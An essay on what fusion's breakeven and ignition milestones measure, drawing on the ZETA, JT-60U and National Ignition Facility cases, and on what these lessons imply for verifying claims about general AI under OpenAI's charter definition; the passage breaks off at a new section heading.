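# Verifiable milestones for general AI, compared with breakeven and ignition in fusion

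## What breakeven and ignition measure, and what one demonstration can show

Nuclear fusion is the joining of light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, the process that powers the Sun. Physicists have tried since the 1950s to generate electricity from it, and they mark their progress with two milestones. At scientific breakeven, a fusion experiment releases as much energy as the experimenters delivered to the fuel. At ignition, in the physical sense, the fuel keeps itself hot enough to continue fusing without outside heating.

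General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. Companies are trying to build it but have not agreed on a measurement that would show they had succeeded. Fusion is an appealing model because one experiment with good instruments can settle whether a machine has broken even. How far that model applies to AGI depends on exactly what the experiment measures.

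### Energy in and energy out

The usual fuel mixes two heavy forms of hydrogen: deuterium, whose nucleus has one neutron, and tritium, whose nucleus has two. Both nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which in practice requires a temperature above 100 million degrees. At such temperatures, electrons separate from their atoms and the gas becomes a plasma. Each fusion produces a helium nucleus, or alpha particle, and a free neutron. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) gives their energies as 3.5 million electronvolts for the alpha particle and 14.1 million for the neutron, so the alpha particle carries about a fifth of the total. The split matters because magnetic fields hold charged particles but not neutrons. In a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel surrounded by strong magnets, the alpha particles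 stay in the plasma for a while and heat the fuel by colliding with it. The neutrons escape into the walls, where a power plant would collect their heat.

Scientific gain, written Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the plasma or, in laser fusion, to the target that holds the fuel. Scientific breakeven is Q = 1. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, reached a Q of about 0.64 in 1997, and the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, passed 1 in December 2022.

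The divisor in Q excludes the electricity that the lasers, magnets and radio transmitters draw. Wall-plug gain, a different ratio, includes it. *Fourth step on the path to fusion energy*, an article by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building its own tokamak, compares Q to calculating the heat that went into a pot of water without counting the heat that leaked past the pot or the energy used by the kitchen lights. The heating energy also leaves the plasma, so at Q = 1 two units of energy come out for every unit that went in, one from fusion and one from the heater.

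### How much of its own heat a plasma supplies

Take a plasma at a steady temperature. Heat leaks out of it all the time, and an equal amount has to come in. Some comes from the outside heaters; call that power P. The rest comes from the alpha particles. The fusion power is Q times P, by the definition of gain, and the alpha particles carry a fifth of it, so they supply QP/5. The plasma's own share of its heating is therefore

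$$\frac{QP/5}{P + QP/5} = \frac{Q}{Q+5}.$$

| Gain (Q) | Heat from alpha particles per unit of outside heat | Plasma's own share | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 17% | scientific breakeven |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | burning plasma |
| 10 | 2 | 67% | target of ITER, the large tokamak under construction in France |
| unlimited | no outside heat | 100% | ignition, in the physical sense |

In a burning plasma, the fusion reactions supply at least as much of the heat as the external heaters do. The threshold for deuterium and tritium is Q = 5. It would be different for another fuel, because the reactions would divide their energy differently between charged and neutral particles.

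Physicists have observed this heating directly, though at a low level. In 1997 the JET team varied the proportions of deuterium and tritium between plasmas to separate heating by alpha particles from other effects of changing the fuel. *Focus On*, a history and guide to JET (Mlynář 2007), reports that 1.3 megawatts of alpha heating raised the temperature of the electrons at the centre by about 15 million degrees, with an uncertainty of less than 20%. Experiments on TFTR, an American tokamak, had detected the effect earlier, but there the alpha particles supplied only 3% of the heating and the signal was only twice the scatter between pulses.

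At breakeven, five sixths of the heat still comes from outside. If the heaters are switched off, the plasma cools and stops fusing, just as it would at a gain of 0.9. The plasma does not change abruptly at Q = 1. Q = 1 is the point where the fusion energy released equals the heating energy supplied, and physicists could have picked another value as the milestone.

The same fraction, Q/(Q+5), also roughly measures how close a plasma is to ignition. Fusion heating grows with the square of the density, since two nuclei have to meet. Heat leakage grows with the density divided by the energy confinement time, which is the time the plasma would take to lose its heat at the current rate. At a fixed temperature, the ratio of the two, which is the plasma's own share of its heating, therefore rises in proportion to density multiplied by confinement time. This share is 1/6 at breakeven and 1 at ignition,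 so breakeven should take about a sixth of the density-time product that ignition takes. Mlynář likewise describes ignition as about six times more demanding. Wurzel and Hsu include the energy that the plasma radiates away, which this estimate leaves out, and their minimum values for breakeven and ignition differ by a factor of 6.4.

Suppose a tokamak is at breakeven and its builders double the confinement time, keeping density and temperature the same. The gain, Q, rises from 1 to 2.5. Doubling the confinement time again raises Q to 10, and increasing it by a further 50% ignites the plasma. This finite improvement in confinement makes Q infinite because Q is fusion power divided by external heating power, and an ignited plasma needs no external heating.

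At ignition, the plasma's behaviour changes. The operators can turn off the heaters and the fusion continues. Past that point, the plasma heats itself faster than it loses energy, so its temperature rises until the fuel runs down or the losses catch up. An observer could tell an ignited plasma from an unignited one without knowing Q, but recognising breakeven requires knowing Q.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems describes Q = 1 as an inflection point, after which a machine becomes easier and easier to run. This is partly right, because each tenfold increase in gain requires a smaller improvement in the density-time product: roughly eightfold from 0.1 to 1, fourfold from 1 to 10, and less than one and a half times from 10 to 100. But the change is gradual, and the curve has no bend at Q = 1. The company also has a reason to promote the milestone, since it hopes to be the first to pass Q = 1 with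 a commercially relevant machine. Wurzel and Hsu make a better case for the milestone, arguing that reaching breakeven means very significant plasma-physics problems have been solved, though not all of them.

All this holds for magnetic machines, where the plasma absorbs around nine tenths of the heat sent into it. Strictly, the formula needs the fuel gain, which counts only the energy that the fuel absorbs; for a tokamak, this correction raises the share at breakeven from 17% to about 18%. In laser fusion, the fuel absorbs far less. At the National Ignition Facility, the lasers heat a small metal can, which gives off X-rays that crush the fuel pellet inside it. By Wurzel and Hsu's figures, the fuel absorbs about 0.9% of the laser energy. To match the laser energy, fusion has to release about 110 times what the fuel absorbed, and hardly any fuel can do that without igniting. Wurzel and Hsu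 conclude that laser fusion effectively has to ignite in order to break even. Q = 1 is therefore an arbitrary threshold for magnetic machines, but in laser fusion it lies close to ignition, which is a real physical change.

### Lawson's question about a useful reactor

John Lawson, who first worked out such requirements, was an engineer at Harwell, the British atomic research centre. He heard about fusion because he shared an office with the head of Harwell's main fusion experiment. While his colleagues were thinking about ways to make nuclei fuse, Lawson wanted to check that a complete system would produce more energy than it consumed. In 1955 he wrote a short secret report, *Some Criteria for a Useful Thermonuclear Reactor*, which Britain declassified in 1957. "My work was always negative," he told an interviewer decades later, in a conversation that Mlynář prints, meaning that he tended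 to show which ideas would not work.

In one of the two cases Lawson treated, the reactor traps the charged particles from fusion and runs on their heat alone. That heat must at least replace the energy the plasma loses as X-rays, which it emits whenever electrons swerve past nuclei. Both the heating and the radiation grow with the square of the density, so the balance between them depends only on temperature. For deuterium and tritium, the heating overtakes the radiation at about 50 million degrees. Below that temperature, no amount of fuel or insulation produces ignition.

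In the other case the reactor works in pulses, all the fusion products escape, and the operators supply the heat throughout. Lawson found that the gain in this case depends only on the temperature and the product of density and pulse length. He then asked how much gain would be useful. If the plant can turn a third of the heat leaving the plasma into useful energy, it needs three units of heat coming out to replace one unit of heating. One of these is the heating energy itself. Fusion has to provide the other two, so a useful reactor needs a gain of 2. In the table above, a gain of 2 would correspond to a self-heating share of 29%, which, like 17%, is not a physical threshold. Lawson's figure comes from the efficiency of the power plant.

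For a reactor of this kind that breeds its own tritium from lithium, he put the minimum temperature at 30 million degrees and the minimum product of density and time at 10<sup>14</sup> (density in particles per cubic centimetre, time in seconds). The temperature can be lower than 50 million degrees because this plasma does not have to heat itself. He added that the conditions "though necessary are far from sufficient".

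Entler explains in *Lawsonovo kriterium* (in Czech) that Lawson's original criterion concerned the energy balance of the whole power station, and that physicists later defined the criteria for scientific breakeven and ignition for the fuel alone. All of these criteria have been named after Lawson. In *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2025) recommend the plural, "Lawson criteria", because temperature and the density-time product are separate requirements, and they ask writers to say which gain the criteria are for.

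Physics Today's *MIT tokamak Alcator C exceeds Lawson criterion* (February 1984) gave the criterion as a density-time product of 6×10<sup>13</sup>, a minimum that applies at any temperature. Lawson's own figure for a useful reactor was 10<sup>14</sup>, and the minimum for ignition in Wurzel and Hsu's tables is 1.6×10<sup>14</sup> in the same units. An obituary of Lawson, *Fusion Pioneer John Lawson Passes, Age 84* (2008), noted that no experiment had yet reached the required product at the required temperature. Both statements can be true because the MIT team had met the 1984 article's density-time condition but not the temperature condition, a distinction obscured by the headline's reference to a single "Lawson criterion".

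Physicists often combine both conditions into one number, the triple product, which is density times temperature times energy confinement time. This works between about 100 and 200 million degrees, where the density-time product a plasma needs falls roughly in inverse proportion to temperature, so the required triple product stays nearly constant. Outside that range the shortcut fails. An experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, which crushes magnetised fuel inside a metal cylinder, reached a triple product level with the breakeven line on a well-known chart of fusion records. It was still far from breakeven, because its plasma was at 30 million degrees and the line assumes more than 200 million. The machine with the highest triple product also need not have the highest gain. Among tokamaks, TFTR holds the record for triple product, thanks to unusually hot plasmas in 1996,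 while JET holds the record for gain.

### Five questions for any milestone

These cases suggest questions to ask when someone says a fusion or AI milestone has been reached. Each question has a good answer for scientific breakeven, and the full answers are useful for comparison.

1. What quantity does the claimant measure? For breakeven it is the energy from fusion divided by the energy delivered. Density, temperature and the triple product help to predict that ratio, and none of them can replace it.

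2. Inside what system boundary? Physicists draw the line at the vacuum vessel of a tokamak or at the target of a laser, and add up whatever crosses it. Some room for choice remains. The JET team, for instance, subtracted the power that was going into warming the plasma up, which makes the divisor smaller and the gain larger.

3. Against what threshold, and did anyone fix it beforehand? The threshold is 1. It may be arbitrary for a tokamak, but it stood in the literature for decades before any machine reached it, and so nobody could choose it to suit a result.

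4. Who measures, and with what instrument? Each deuterium-tritium reaction releases one neutron, so a calibrated neutron counter counts reactions. JET's record of 16.1 megawatts corresponds to nearly six billion billion neutrons a second. Other people can check the sum from published data: for JET's best gain, Mlynář prints 0.65, Wurzel and Hsu 0.64, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems 0.63.

5. Is one success enough? For breakeven it is. The claim is that a plasma can return more energy than it received, and one properly measured shot proves that it can. A hundred failures the next month would be embarrassing and would leave the proof standing.

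When Wurzel and Hsu compiled seventy years of fusion results, they accepted a set of values only if all of them came from a single shot, or from several shots that reproduced one another well. This rule prevented a laboratory from being credited with a record that combined its best temperature from one shot with its best density from a dissimilar one.

A single demonstration shows that something is possible, but not how often the machine works or what its energy would cost. Wurzel and Hsu show gain as one of three equally important axes on the way to commercial fusion, along with economics and social acceptance. They note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with a lower record on temperature and confinement than the leading tokamaks and lasers, because they expect those designs to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept. The order in which designs break even may therefore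 have little to do with which one sells electricity first.

### OpenAI's definition of general AI

The best-known definition of general AI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is fairly concrete for a definition of AGI, because it concerns what systems do and avoids any argument about whether they think or understand.

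OpenAI's definition names a quantity, performance at paid work compared with people, but only in outline. OpenAI does not say which people, and outperforming a typical accountant is much easier than outperforming a very good one. It also does not say whether performance means quality, speed, cost or some mixture of them.

The charter's threshold is the word "most", which has the merit of having been there since 2018. But "most" is a proportion, and the charter does not define the total. For example, an economy might have 40 hours of desk work at $60 an hour and 60 hours of manual work at $25. A system that beats people at all of the desk work and none of the manual work would beat them at about 62% of the work measured by wages, but only 40% measured by hours. It would be AGI by the first measure and not by the second, even if everyone agreed on what it could do.

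The charter does not answer the remaining three questions. It says "highly autonomous" but does not specify how much a person may still do, such as setting the task, checking the result or stepping in when the system gets stuck. The plural "systems" makes it unclear whether one system must do all this work or whether a thousand specialised ones would count together, which the single-shot rule would exclude in fusion. OpenAI names no judge or test, and it does not say how many successes at a job amount to outperforming the people who do it. One success at one job cannot be enough, because the claim covers most of an economy, but one long examination of one system might be if somebody had settled the list of jobs and the pass mark in advance.

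OpenAI attached a promise to this definition. If another project that shares its values and concern for safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI has committed to stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter's example of a trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". That is a forecast, so two honest people can look at the same evidence, put the chance at 40% and 60%, and disagree about whether the promise is due.

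OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". This description does not mention work, so it would need a different kind of test. In April 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, which repeats that the mission is to make AGI benefit all of humanity but does not define AGI.

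## ZETA and "equivalent" breakeven: fusion claims from indirect evidence

If a machine really released the energy, a neutron counter can settle whether it has broken even. Physicists have also announced fusion results that they inferred from a proxy, which is something measured in place of the thing claimed. The most famous failure of a proxy in fusion happened at Harwell, within three years of Lawson's report.

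### The neutrons at Harwell

ZETA, short for Zero Energy Thermonuclear Assembly, was a hollow aluminium ring three metres across. Its operators let in a little deuterium gas and drove a current of up to 200,000 amps around the ring. The current heated the gas, and its magnetic field squeezed the gas away from the walls, an effect called a pinch. Earlier pinches had bent into the walls within millionths of a second. The Harwell team added a second magnetic field, which kept the pinch off the walls for up to five thousandths of a second, according to TIME's *Toward H-Power*.

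ZETA started up in July 1957 on ordinary hydrogen. In August the team switched to deuterium, and on the evening of the 30th the machine produced large numbers of neutrons (ITER, *How the "Zeta fiasco" pulled fusion out of secrecy*, 2018). The team had hoped for neutrons, because one of the two common reactions between deuterium nuclei releases one. But neutrons alone could not show that the fusion was thermonuclear, meaning that it happened because the gas as a whole was hot. Since the 1930s physicists had been able to fuse deuterium by accelerating some nuclei in an electric field and letting them hit others. That method always uses more energy than it yields (Pease, *The story of 'Britain's Sputnik'*, 2008), and only thermonuclear fusion could lead to a power station.

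The argument therefore depended on the temperature, which the team inferred from the gas's light. Light from atoms moving towards an instrument shifts towards the blue, and light from atoms moving away shifts towards the red, so a hotter gas has broader spectral lines. The widths suggested temperatures of up to 5 million degrees. At that temperature, thermonuclear fusion should have produced about as many neutrons as the team counted, so the two separate measurements seemed to agree.

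The team knew that the neutrons might have another explanation. On 11 November 1957 the minister Reginald Maudling told Parliament that they probably came from thermonuclear reactions "but may possibly be due to other complex nuclear processes" (Hansard, 1957).

### "90 percent certain"

Harwell held its press conference on 24 January 1958. ITER's *Back to the future* gives the date as 25 January, but the organisation's fuller account gives the 24th, with headlines the next morning. Austin's *Captain First Officer* confirms that the journal Nature published the results on the 25th. Some cameras had arrived before the conference, since British Movietone News' newsreel *Zeta* (1958), which includes Cockcroft speaking, has a submission date of 22 January.

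Thonemann, Butt and colleagues (1958) took no firm position in *Controlled Release of Thermonuclear Energy* on where the neutrons came from. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, was also noncommittal in the statement he read to some 400 media representatives. He said that the neutrons had appeared in about the numbers expected from thermonuclear reactions, but warned that instabilities in the current could also accelerate nuclei and produce neutrons, and that "in no case have the neutrons been definitely proved" to be thermonuclear.

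After repeated questions from reporters, Cockcroft said that he was "90 percent certain". TIME reported a much weaker claim, that he was 90% certain at least some of the neutrons were thermonuclear. Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA group, and James Tuck, who ran the corresponding work at Los Alamos, would not commit themselves. Willard Libby of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that nobody on either side of the Atlantic was certain. *Britain takes first step to H-power* (Gritten, 1958) quotes him as telling reporters, "If we knew that, then it would be a major break-through."

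The newspapers described ZETA as a British sun. Nature's editorial congratulated the scientists on "the successful control of the thermonuclear reaction", which the Harwell paper had not claimed. Four days after the press conference, a member of Parliament asked for a plain-language account of the "successful experiment at Harwell in fusing hydrogen atoms" (Hansard, 1958). Cockcroft had encouraged this by calling the discovery greater than Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the previous autumn.

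Alan Gibson, one of the ZETA scientists, later defended the 90% as "a reasonable, honest estimate" and blamed journalists for treating it as certain. R. S. Pease, another member of the team, says in his foreword to a history of British fusion research co-written by Lawson that excitement overrode the judgement of those in command. Gibson has a point, since someone who is 90% sure will sometimes be wrong. But Harwell had gathered the press to hear about a result, and Cockcroft could give only an estimate on the question everyone cared about.

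### How a cool gas made neutrons

Lyman Spitzer, who founded American fusion research, published a sceptical note alongside the ZETA results. His calculations, which contradicted the reported numbers, suggested that the machine put energy into the gas too slowly to reach 5 million degrees in so short a pulse. He wrote that "some unknown mechanism would appear to be involved". Other American physicists estimated the temperature of pinch machines from how well the gas conducted electricity, and got about a tenth of the temperature inferred from the neutrons.

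Wurzel and Hsu's tables list the temperature of ZETA's nuclei as about 1 million degrees, for discharges slightly below the maximum current. Only the fastest nuclei can fuse in a gas this cool, and cooling it removes most of them. By the standard formula for deuterium, a drop from 5 million degrees to 1 million cuts the reaction rate by a factor of about 15 million. If the lower temperature was right, almost none of the neutrons could have been thermonuclear.

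The unknown mechanism was the one Cockcroft had warned about. Small, fast ripples were running through the pinch, although it looked steady. As these deformed the current channel, its magnetic field changed quickly, creating electric fields that accelerated a small number of deuterium nuclei to high speed. Some of these fast nuclei fused with slow ones and released neutrons, while the rest of the gas stayed far too cold for thermonuclear fusion.

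Measuring the neutrons' motion could distinguish the two explanations. In a hot gas, the nuclei move in all directions, so the neutrons have no preferred direction. If an electric field has pushed the nuclei along the current, the neutrons pick up some of that forward motion. Basil Rose, who worked on a particle accelerator in the same converted hangar as ZETA, had a cloud chamber that could measure the neutrons' energies and paths. In February and March 1958 he found a preferred direction. When he had the operators reverse the current, that direction reversed too.

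Harwell withdrew the claim in May, less than four months after making it. The team had counted the neutrons correctly but was wrong about what produced them. At least 95% were not thermonuclear, though the remaining 5% left room for Cockcroft's "at least some". TIME reported that the non-thermonuclear neutrons apparently came from fast atoms striking slow ones, which experts did not class as real thermonuclear fusion. ITER's *The "doughnut method" and the Perhapstron* (2008) is right that the neutrons were real, but goes too far in saying they had nothing to do with actual fusion. Nuclei did fuse in ZETA, by a process physicists had known since the 1930s.

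### Breakeven on paper

In August 1998, the team at JT-60U, a Japanese tokamak, announced an "equivalent" gain of 1.25, which looks like breakeven (QST, *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 46*, 1998). The plasma was pure deuterium. The machine was not equipped for tritium, which is radioactive and would have added cost and safety risks, according to the encyclopedia article *JT-60*. Equivalent gain is an estimate of what the same plasma would have returned if half of its fuel had been tritium.

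*JT-60U High Performance Regimes*, the primary overview, by Ishida, gives the numbers for the record discharge. A more specialised paper by Fujita, Kamada and colleagues reports the same figure. The gain from the actual deuterium reactions was 0.0056. The team made three main assumptions to get from that to 1.25, which is more than 200 times higher.

- The fuel is an even mixture of deuterium and tritium, which reacts far more readily than deuterium alone and releases more energy per reaction.
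- The heating beams still consist of deuterium, at the energy the experimenters used.
- Heat that is still raising the plasma's temperature does not count as heat needed to sustain it.

Without the last assumption, the divisor would have included all the heating, and the same calculation would have given between 0.7 and 0.8 instead of 1.25. The plasma was absorbing 11.8 megawatts from the beams while its stored energy rose at 5.2 megawatts, so over two fifths of that heating was warming it up. Subtracting this power is reasonable for estimating how the plasma would perform in a steady state, with the heaters only replacing losses, but the operators never held it in that state. The 1.25 lasted about a hundredth of a second, according to QST's *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 53* (1999); the following year the team sustained about 0.5 for longer.

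Wurzel and Hsu make a related adjustment. Ishida subtracts the heat that was warming the plasma and reports an energy confinement time of 1.07 seconds. Wurzel and Hsu divide the stored energy by all the absorbed beam power and list 0.69 seconds for the same discharge. The two values follow from different conventions and neither is a mistake, but a reader who compares one team's figure with another team's threshold can easily go wrong.

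The Japanese team accounted for non-thermonuclear fusion, the problem that had undermined the ZETA claim. Heating beams fire fast deuterium into slower deuterium, so some of the fusion in any beam-heated tokamak is non-thermonuclear. Ishida calculates that 82% of the reactions in the record discharge were thermal. The result was also repeatable, since 15 discharges in the same series had an equivalent gain above 1.

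It is hard to judge how well results in deuterium predict performance in deuterium-tritium, because few machines have run on both fuels. Before TFTR began using tritium, researchers predicted an equivalent gain of 0.32, and the machine later reached 0.28. An error of that size would still leave JT-60U above 1. JET had an equivalent gain of 1.14 by 1992, but its best real gain, in 1997, was only 0.63. The gap between JET's figures does not measure the error of the method, because they come from different discharges and may not use the same divisor, but it does show that a machine can reach equivalent breakeven and still be far from actual breakeven.

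Researchers still have good reasons to report the figure. They can use it to compare machines that run on different fuels and to judge whether a plasma justifies the difficulty of using tritium. The difficult part of magnetic fusion is achieving the necessary temperature, density and confinement, and a deuterium experiment tests all three. Wurzel and Hsu therefore include JT-60U in their charts of plasma conditions, such as the triple product.

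They leave the Japanese equivalent gain of 1.25 out of their chart of gain, where they "recognize only actual fusion energy released", so JET holds the tokamak record there. Commonwealth Fusion Systems also advises readers to be skeptical of equivalent gain because "it doesn't count in this milestone". Excluding it suits the company's own plans, but it is also correct, because the Japanese figure is a forecast for an experiment that nobody performed, and the energy was never released.

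### Ruling out the alternatives

Advising Harwell to consider other explanations before announcing the ZETA result would not have helped, because it had already done so. A minister had mentioned one in Parliament ten weeks earlier, and Cockcroft described it at the announcement. But Harwell had not decided which measurement would exclude that explanation and waited for the result. Cockcroft said there were too few neutrons to measure their energies or directions, but Rose made such measurements within about two months, using equipment from the same building.

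Soviet physicists handled a similar problem better in 1968, when they reported a temperature of 10 million degrees in their T-3 tokamak. Any such claim was open to suspicion after ZETA, and they invited a team of British rivals to check it. The British used their own instrument to measure the temperature from the way electrons scatter laser light, a method that ZETA researchers had helped to develop. Their measurements did not depend on neutrons, and they confirmed the Soviet result.

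Checking the detectors can confirm that neutrons were produced without ruling out other explanations for where they came from. *Fusion shown with projectile approach for first time, validated by UKAEA*, from the British company First Light Fusion, describes such a check. Before the company announced that it had produced fusion neutrons, the UK Atomic Energy Authority spent over three months reviewing its detectors, calibration and statistics, and watched a shot. ZETA's detectors might have passed a similar review, because ZETA did produce neutrons.

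The ZETA and JT-60U cases support naming in advance the rival explanations that a measurement must exclude, along with a test for each. For ZETA, the rival explanation was that a small group of accelerated nuclei had produced the neutrons, and the test was to measure the neutrons' direction. For JT-60U, the main open question is whether the plasma would have behaved the same way with tritium, which only an experiment with tritium could settle. When an AI system passes an exam meant to show general ability, one rival explanation is that its training data contained the answers. The examiners can exclude that by writing new questions and keeping them secret until the test.

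## The National Ignition Facility: one laser, two definitions of ignition

Between August 2021 and December 2022, scientists and managers at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) disagreed about whether to call its result ignition. Nobody doubted the neutrons or the fusion, whereas the physicists at Harwell had counted their neutrons correctly but disagreed about where the neutrons came from.

### From laser light to burning fuel

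Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs NIF mainly for nuclear weapons research. The United States stopped testing its weapons in 1992, and Livermore's physicists use tiny fusion explosions to check the computer programs that simulate large ones.

*Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb et al., 2024) describes the target. The outer part is a metal can, called a hohlraum, about 11 millimetres tall and 6 wide. A hollow diamond capsule 2 millimetres across hangs in the middle. A layer of frozen deuterium and tritium, thinner than a human hair, coats the inside of the capsule, and a little vapour of the same fuel fills the centre.

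The laser's 192 beams enter the can through holes at its ends and hit the inner wall, not the capsule. They heat the wall until it gives off X-rays, which fill the can at more than 3 million degrees. The X-rays boil away the outside of the diamond shell. As that material flies outwards, it pushes the rest of the shell inwards, like a rocket, at nearly 400 kilometres a second. The collapsing shell squeezes the frozen fuel to more than a thousand times its original density and heats the vapour in the centre, which physicists call the hot spot.

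In a clean implosion, the hot spot starts to heat itself at about 50 million degrees, the temperature Lawson had calculated for a self-heating plasma. If the alpha particles heat the hot spot faster than it loses energy, the burn spreads into the cold, dense fuel around it. Only the fuel's inertia holds it together, so it flies apart after about 100 trillionths of a second.

### A definition chosen for a cliff

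A National Research Council committee reviewed the plans for NIF in *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997). For its own purposes, it defined ignition as a target gain greater than 1, counting all the laser energy that reaches the target. Target gain is the same ratio as scientific gain. The committee admitted that the meaning of ignition was "not necessarily a point of consensus" among researchers. Physicists call its definition the Academy's because the Council worked for the National Academy of Sciences.

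The committee based this choice on Livermore's prediction of how much fusion energy a target would release at different laser energies. The predicted yield stayed near zero, then rose to its full value over a small range of laser energy. At the planned energy, the predicted gain was about 6. With such a steep rise, nearly every target would either release very little fusion energy or give a large gain, so a threshold of 1 would separate the two about as well as 0.5 or 3.

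The committee also marked two physical events lower on the curve. At a gain of about 0.1, heating by alpha particles would double the temperature at the centre. At about 0.3, the burn would start to spread into the cold fuel. The National Academies' *Executive Summary* of the review uses both senses of ignition. The main text describes a condition in which the first fusion reactions set off more before the fuel flies apart, while a footnote gives the energy definition. This caused no trouble in 1997 because everyone expected a target that met one definition to meet the other.

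The committee judged ignition "likely, but not guaranteed". NIF opened in 2009, five years late and at a cost of $3.5 billion. Its scientists were confident that they would achieve ignition within two years, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion* (2021). They missed their 2012 target. The formal campaign ended on 30 September that year, and the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the Prospects for Inertial Fusion Energy* (2013) expected the effort to continue at a reduced level. In 2016 the government agency that funds NIF doubted that the laser would ever achieve ignition.

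*Achieving a burning plasma on the National Ignition Facility Laser* (Callahan, 2021) describes the problems in the first campaign and the changes the team made afterward. The campaign's best shots released about 2.5 kilojoules, well under 1% of the laser energy. The thin plastic film that held the capsule in place disturbed its collapse, and gas in the hohlraum scattered some of the laser light. Over the next nine years, the team replaced plastic capsules with diamond ones and thinned the gas. They also narrowed the tube that fills the capsule with fuel, because it let capsule material into the hot spot. In February 2021, a shot released 170 kilojoules, for a target gain of 0.09.

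### The shot of 8 August 2021

Six months later, the team fired 1.92 megajoules of laser light at a capsule and got 1.37 megajoules of fusion energy. (A megajoule is roughly the energy of a one-tonne car travelling at 160 kilometres an hour.) They had shrunk the hohlraum's entrance holes so that less heat escaped, and used the saved energy to push on the capsule for longer. The capsule also had far fewer defects and a narrower fill tube.

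Dividing the yield of 1.37 megajoules by the laser energy of 1.92 megajoules gives a target gain of 0.71, although the team quoted 0.72. Both inputs later changed slightly. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues list a yield of 1.3 megajoules, with an uncertainty of 0.07, and a laser energy of 1.89 megajoules, corrected because neutrons from the fusion had disturbed the instruments that measure the laser light. The gain is well below 1 with either set of figures.

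The team also reported a capsule gain of 5.8, which is the yield divided by the X-ray energy that the capsule absorbed. The capsule must therefore have absorbed

$$\frac{1.37\ \text{MJ}}{5.8} \approx 0.236\ \text{MJ},$$

or about 236 kilojoules, an eighth of the laser light. Most of the rest heated the walls of the hohlraum. The fuel inside the capsule absorbed less still. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues give the fuel gain as 73, which works out at roughly 19 kilojoules. The same shot thus had a gain of 0.7, 6 or 73, depending on the system boundary, and all three numbers leave out the electricity that the laser draws.

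### Two claims to the same word

In a 17 August statement carried by R&D World, Livermore said the shot had put its researchers "at the threshold of fusion ignition". Physics Today noted that the laboratory did not declare ignition, because the yield was below the laser energy and so did not meet the 1997 definition. But Michael Campbell, who directed a laser laboratory at the University of Rochester, said that NIF had achieved ignition by most scientific measures. Stephen Bodner, a persistent critic of NIF's approach, said the result was close enough for him.

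Some of Livermore's physicists did not accept the official wording. At a conference that November, Debra Callahan, who helped design the shots, announced that NIF had achieved ignition. Wright (2021) reports in *Ignition First in a Fusion Reaction* that Callahan thought the relevant input was the energy reaching the capsule, and that the capsule had released almost six times as much. But capsule gain is still a ratio of energy out to energy in, measured at the capsule rather than the whole target, and a value of 1 has no more physical significance than a target gain of 1.

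Cartlidge (2022), in *National Ignition Facility's laser-fusion milestone ignites debate*, reports that Omar Hurricane, chief scientist of Livermore's fusion programme, considered the physical definition of ignition, self-heating that exceeds all losses, the one that really counts. Hurricane called energy breakeven "the next public relations event", but also a milestone he and his colleagues wanted to reach.

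Hurricane's evidence was that the August shot satisfied nine formulations of the Lawson criterion adapted to laser fusion. They differ in which measured or inferred quantities they use. A typical one has the form

$$G = p\,\tau\,H(T) > 1,$$

where p is the peak pressure in the hot spot, τ is the time for which the fuel stays compressed, and H depends on the temperature T and on how much capsule material has leaked into the fuel. Above 1, the self-heating wins. The table compares the August shot with one before it and one after it, using the figures of Abu-Shawareb and colleagues.

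| | February 2021 | August 2021 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion yield (megajoules) | 0.17 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Target gain | 0.09 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Hot-spot temperature (million degrees) | 66 | 126 | 152 |
| Pressure × burn time (February 2021 = 1) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Lawson criterion G (ignition above 1) | 0.32–0.36 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Between February and August 2021, the temperature nearly doubled, while the product of pressure and burn time rose by only a fifth. Physicists expect this pattern from fuel that heats itself, because it gets much hotter and then blows apart sooner. Over the same period, G rose eightfold and passed 1. Between August 2021 and December 2022, G rose by only a third, even though target gain passed 1 in that period. On these figures, Hurricane was right about the physics, because the large change had already happened by August 2021.

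The physical definition is harder to apply, though. Switching off the heaters would test a tokamak but not NIF, where the laser has already been off for about a billionth of a second when the fuel burns, whether or not it ignites. Physicists have to infer the pressure from other measurements, and they use the duration of the burn because they cannot measure τ in its strict sense. Jeremy Chittenden of Imperial College London told Wright that ignition fundamentally means self-sustaining fusion, but that what happens inside the fuel is very hard to see directly. This is why researchers adopted definitions based on energy. Callahan's slides, subtitled "Igniting, by most definitions", mark the boundary of ignition on one chart as uncertain because it comes from simulations.

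The nine formulations agree, so the August result is unlikely to have depended on a convenient choice of formula. This agreement is weaker evidence than nine experiments would be, because the formulations all use measurements of the same shot. An independent analysis also concluded that the shot had ignited.

The laboratory had its own good reason not to claim ignition under another definition. Its scientists had tried for years to reach a published threshold and had just come closer than ever before. If they had then announced that a different definition was the right one, many people would have suspected them of changing the standard to claim success, even if the physics was sound. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *At the Threshold of Ignition* uses only the Academy's definition and reports a yield of about 70% of the goal.

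Livermore did not keep to this wording. A year after the August shot, Padilla (2022) wrote for the laboratory that the shot had put researchers "at the threshold of fusion gain and achieving scientific ignition". Four months later the director, Kim Budil, again described it as the threshold of ignition, in a news release that Public (2022) distributed.

### The repeats that fell short

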